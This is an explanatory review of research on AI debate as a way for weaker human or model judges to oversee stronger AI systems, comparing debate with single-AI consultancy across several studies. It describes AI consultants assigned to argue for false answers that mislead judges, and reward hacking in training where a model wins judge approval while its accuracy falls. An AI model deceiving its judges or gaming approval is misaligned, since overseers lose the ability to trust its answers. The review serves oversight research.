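Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can often question the AI. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval.

### Stories hidden from the judge

In the first experiments, people wrote the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed judges one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long passage, and found that this did not improve accuracy (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments, which didn't help either. Judges had up to five minutes with the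 passage, and answered 75% of questions correctly with the passage and some excerpts, and 72% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments.

Michael and colleagues hid the passage, a science fiction story, from the judges. The debaters, mostly students from a university debate team, had read it and could reveal short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = .04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

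When GPT-4, a 2023 model, replaced the students, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Judges rejected the wrong answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for it as a consultant, which left few mistakes for an opponent to prevent. But debates between language models about a text hidden from the judges did help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where human judges were right up to 88% of the time.

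Hiding the text from judges seems to explain much of the difference between these results. Debaters who have read something the judge hasn't can supply missing evidence, whereas Parrish's judges could look for it themselves. But the comparisons also differed, since Parrish and colleagues compared debate with no arguments at all, while Michael and colleagues compared it with an adviser who was wrong half of the time, which is easier to beat. Judges who couldn't read the stories also started with almost no opinion, so those experiments couldn't show how debate affects someone who already has one.

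### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played the debaters and consultants and cited reference material. Judges gave an initial answer, read the AI's arguments and questioned it over three rounds, then answered again.

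Because judges answered twice, the change in accuracy splits into two parts:

- Change in accuracy = share corrected (wrong to right) − share misled (right to wrong)

Some of the figures in the last two columns follow from the published ones.

| Judges and method | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
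| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Among mainstream judges, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy (*p* < .01). Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not significant (*p* = .2). Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helps mainstream judges most, but the difference in its advantage between the two groups was not significant (*p* = .13). The sessions were also not independent, because they came from only 68 people.

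Debate and consultancy corrected almost exactly the same share of mainstream judges' mistakes. Final accuracy was still higher after debate (71.1%) than after consultancy (55.9%), because far fewer of the judges who had been right at the start gave up their answer. This accounted for the whole difference.

In the published results, judges' own answers before the sessions matched the consultant's in 62% of cases where the consultant was right and 39% where it was wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 84% and 63%. This means *d′* rose from about 0.6 to 0.7 and *c* fell from zero to −0.7, so consultancy mostly made judges more willing to agree with the consultant. Debates raised *d′* from about 0.7 to 1.05, assuming that judges had no general leaning towards either debater.

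Judges' confidence ratings were also more accurate after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Judges who had heard one consultant would have scored better by always reporting 50% confidence.

Debate's advantage in accuracy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. At the acceptance rates above, people who heard one consultant would be right more often than those who heard a debate (70.1% right overall) if the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. An AI that usually tells the truth may therefore inform people better on its own than in a debate where one side must always defend a falsehood.

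### Unfamiliar technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and topics on which people had weaker opinions. These were ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. The paper reports judgements from 507 people, who each read one debate or consultancy and were told not to look anything up.

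Participants first said whether, for example, supersonic aircraft exist. They then answered a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and concluded that they were not viable. In the debate, one copy of Claude cited Concorde's commercial service, while the other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants then answered the specific question again. In a variant, they answered a different question about the same topic, such as whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 had been on a commercial flight.

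| Method | People | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 58 to 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% | 53 to 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57 to 73 |

The improvement after debate was significant (*p* = .028, corrected for multiple comparisons). Consultancy raised confidence the most and accuracy not at all.

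The debate group's initial accuracy was ten points lower than the consultancy group's, however, so it had more mistakes to correct. We can allow for this by looking separately at people who were right and wrong at first. Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who were initially wrong (35%) and misled 4 of the 38 who were right (11%). Consultancy corrected 16 of 39 (41%) and misled 18 of 41 (44%). At those rates, debate would have raised accuracy by about 12 points instead of 16 if its group had started at 51.3%, as the consultancy group did. Consultancy would have raised it by about 6 points if its group had started at 41.3%, as the debate group did. Debate still improves accuracy more than consultancy after this adjustment, but the difference is smaller than the unadjusted figures suggest.

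The groups are also small, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. Carro and colleagues report no test directly comparing debate with consultancy for human judges. Even the 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 68%. The difference in how many initially correct people were misled, 11% against 44%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

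This matches the COVID-19 result for mainstream judges. In both experiments, debate corrected about as many people as consultancy and misled far fewer. We would expect this if debate helps mainly because nobody hears the false side alone.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. Among people who answered a related question after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the corrected *p*-value was 1.0, so the data are compatible with no transfer. They argue that final accuracy was nearly the same whether people answered the debated question or a related one. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, which is too wide to show that the two are equal. People also answered different questions before and after the debate, and one may have been easier. A comparison group that answered the second question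 without reading a debate would have separated the effect of the debate from any difference in difficulty.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also combined people's answers. They sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three, in which all three people had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant (*p* = .028).

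Part of the groups' larger gain is a mathematical effect of majority voting. If three independent people are each right with probability *p*, a majority of them is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). The individuals in these groups improved by 13 points, from 48% to 61%, so the formula predicts a gain of about 19 points for the groups, from 47% to 66%. Voting amplifies whatever tendency people already have, so it would have lowered accuracy further if the debates had misled most of them.

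Discussion did not have the same benefit. In a separate condition, 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same task to language models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the models that received no instructions about what to believe.

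| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline were significant. The small models were sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

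To imitate people with mistaken views, the researchers also told models to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Debate then raised the overall accuracy of GPT-4o from 54% to 61% and of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%. But when GPT-5.2 was given a false belief, its accuracy fell from 17% to 6%. The researchers told models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so these results may partly reflect which instruction each model followed more closely.

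The paper's title contrasts people, who improved, with weaker models, which did not. Much of that contrast may come from prior knowledge, since the models' training data probably included most of the facts. The models started well above the people, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. After a debate, GPT-5.2 was still right far more often than the human judges. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o as a judge did about as well as people after debates (69.8% against 70.1%). It reached 78.5% when it adopted the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters had access to that information.

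*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes, more specifically, that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In this version of debate, the critic can agree with the solution or attack it. According to the accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, further rounds of rebuttal added nothing beyond the critic's opening speech. If the condition holds generally, a debate between models that share the judge's blind spots will not remove them.

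### Does the method reward truth?

Judge accuracy can be a misleading way to score an oversight method. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows this with a deliberately useless method, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are mostly truthful, the judge will usually be right without checking anything, but would also believe a model that began to lie.

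Their benchmark instead measures how much an AI gains by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the method twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer in the first run, and *p*(false) is the probability assigned to the false answer in the second.

- Agent score difference = ln *p*(true) − ln *p*(false)

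If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the difference in log probability is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so the AI gains nothing by being honest. In a debate where identical debaters write their arguments simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whether the AI's answer is true or false. The two probabilities then add up to 1, so if the judge gives the true answer 0.8, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39.

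As a rough illustration, using the acceptance rates from the COVID-19 experiment for these probabilities gives about 0.29 for consultancy (84% and 63%) and 0.85 for debate (70% and 30%). This calculation doesn't require a guess about how often the AI will lie, whereas the result of comparing accuracies depended on that rate.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the benchmark on 100 grade-school maths problems. The judge was GPT-4o-mini (2024), and some of the models arguing to it had a calculator. Debate scored highest. A single argument, which they use as a simple model of training on approval, did no better than the judge deciding alone, and consultancy did worse. They suggest that talking with the consultant makes judges, or at least this one, easier to manipulate.

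The experiment was small and involved no people. The benchmark also relies on the assumption that models told to argue for a false answer do so about as well as a truly deceptive model would. That assumption can fail, as it did when GPT-4 lied poorly about the science fiction stories and made consultancy look safer than it was with skilled human liars.

### Debate as a training method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate for training models, and until recently most experiments tested it only on finished ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. Each round had three steps:

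1. The model writes a solution.
2. A copy of the model, acting as critic, sees the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.

If *r* is the share of votes for the solution, the solver's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
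|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers ((74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6)). The gain of two points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, much as approval and correctness diverged in the experiments on human feedback. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak and the judge's verdicts reliable for longer. When nobody knows the answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had begun to fall, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is valuable.

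*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern without training a model. On ten programming questions, the researchers generated up to 20 solutions and kept the one most likely to win the judge's approval. This selection lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone but raised it when the judge also heard a critic.

Judge exploitation is still a problem in debate training because a critic can also learn to win votes with bad arguments. The method worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, but some real errors take more words to explain than the limit allows. Letting the solver reply to the critic kept accuracy higher in a test with a deliberately weakened judge, but made no difference with the standard judge.

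In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an article about the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept a dishonest critique if it leads to better solutions. It would not be acceptable in a debate that people read to form their own beliefs, because a false objection can mislead them as easily as a false answer.

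The experiment used problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive but unsound arguments harder to recognise on questions of value or open-ended research. The experiment also had no human readers. The trained model solves more problems, but nobody has tested whether people are better at spotting the mistakes in the solutions it still gets wrong.
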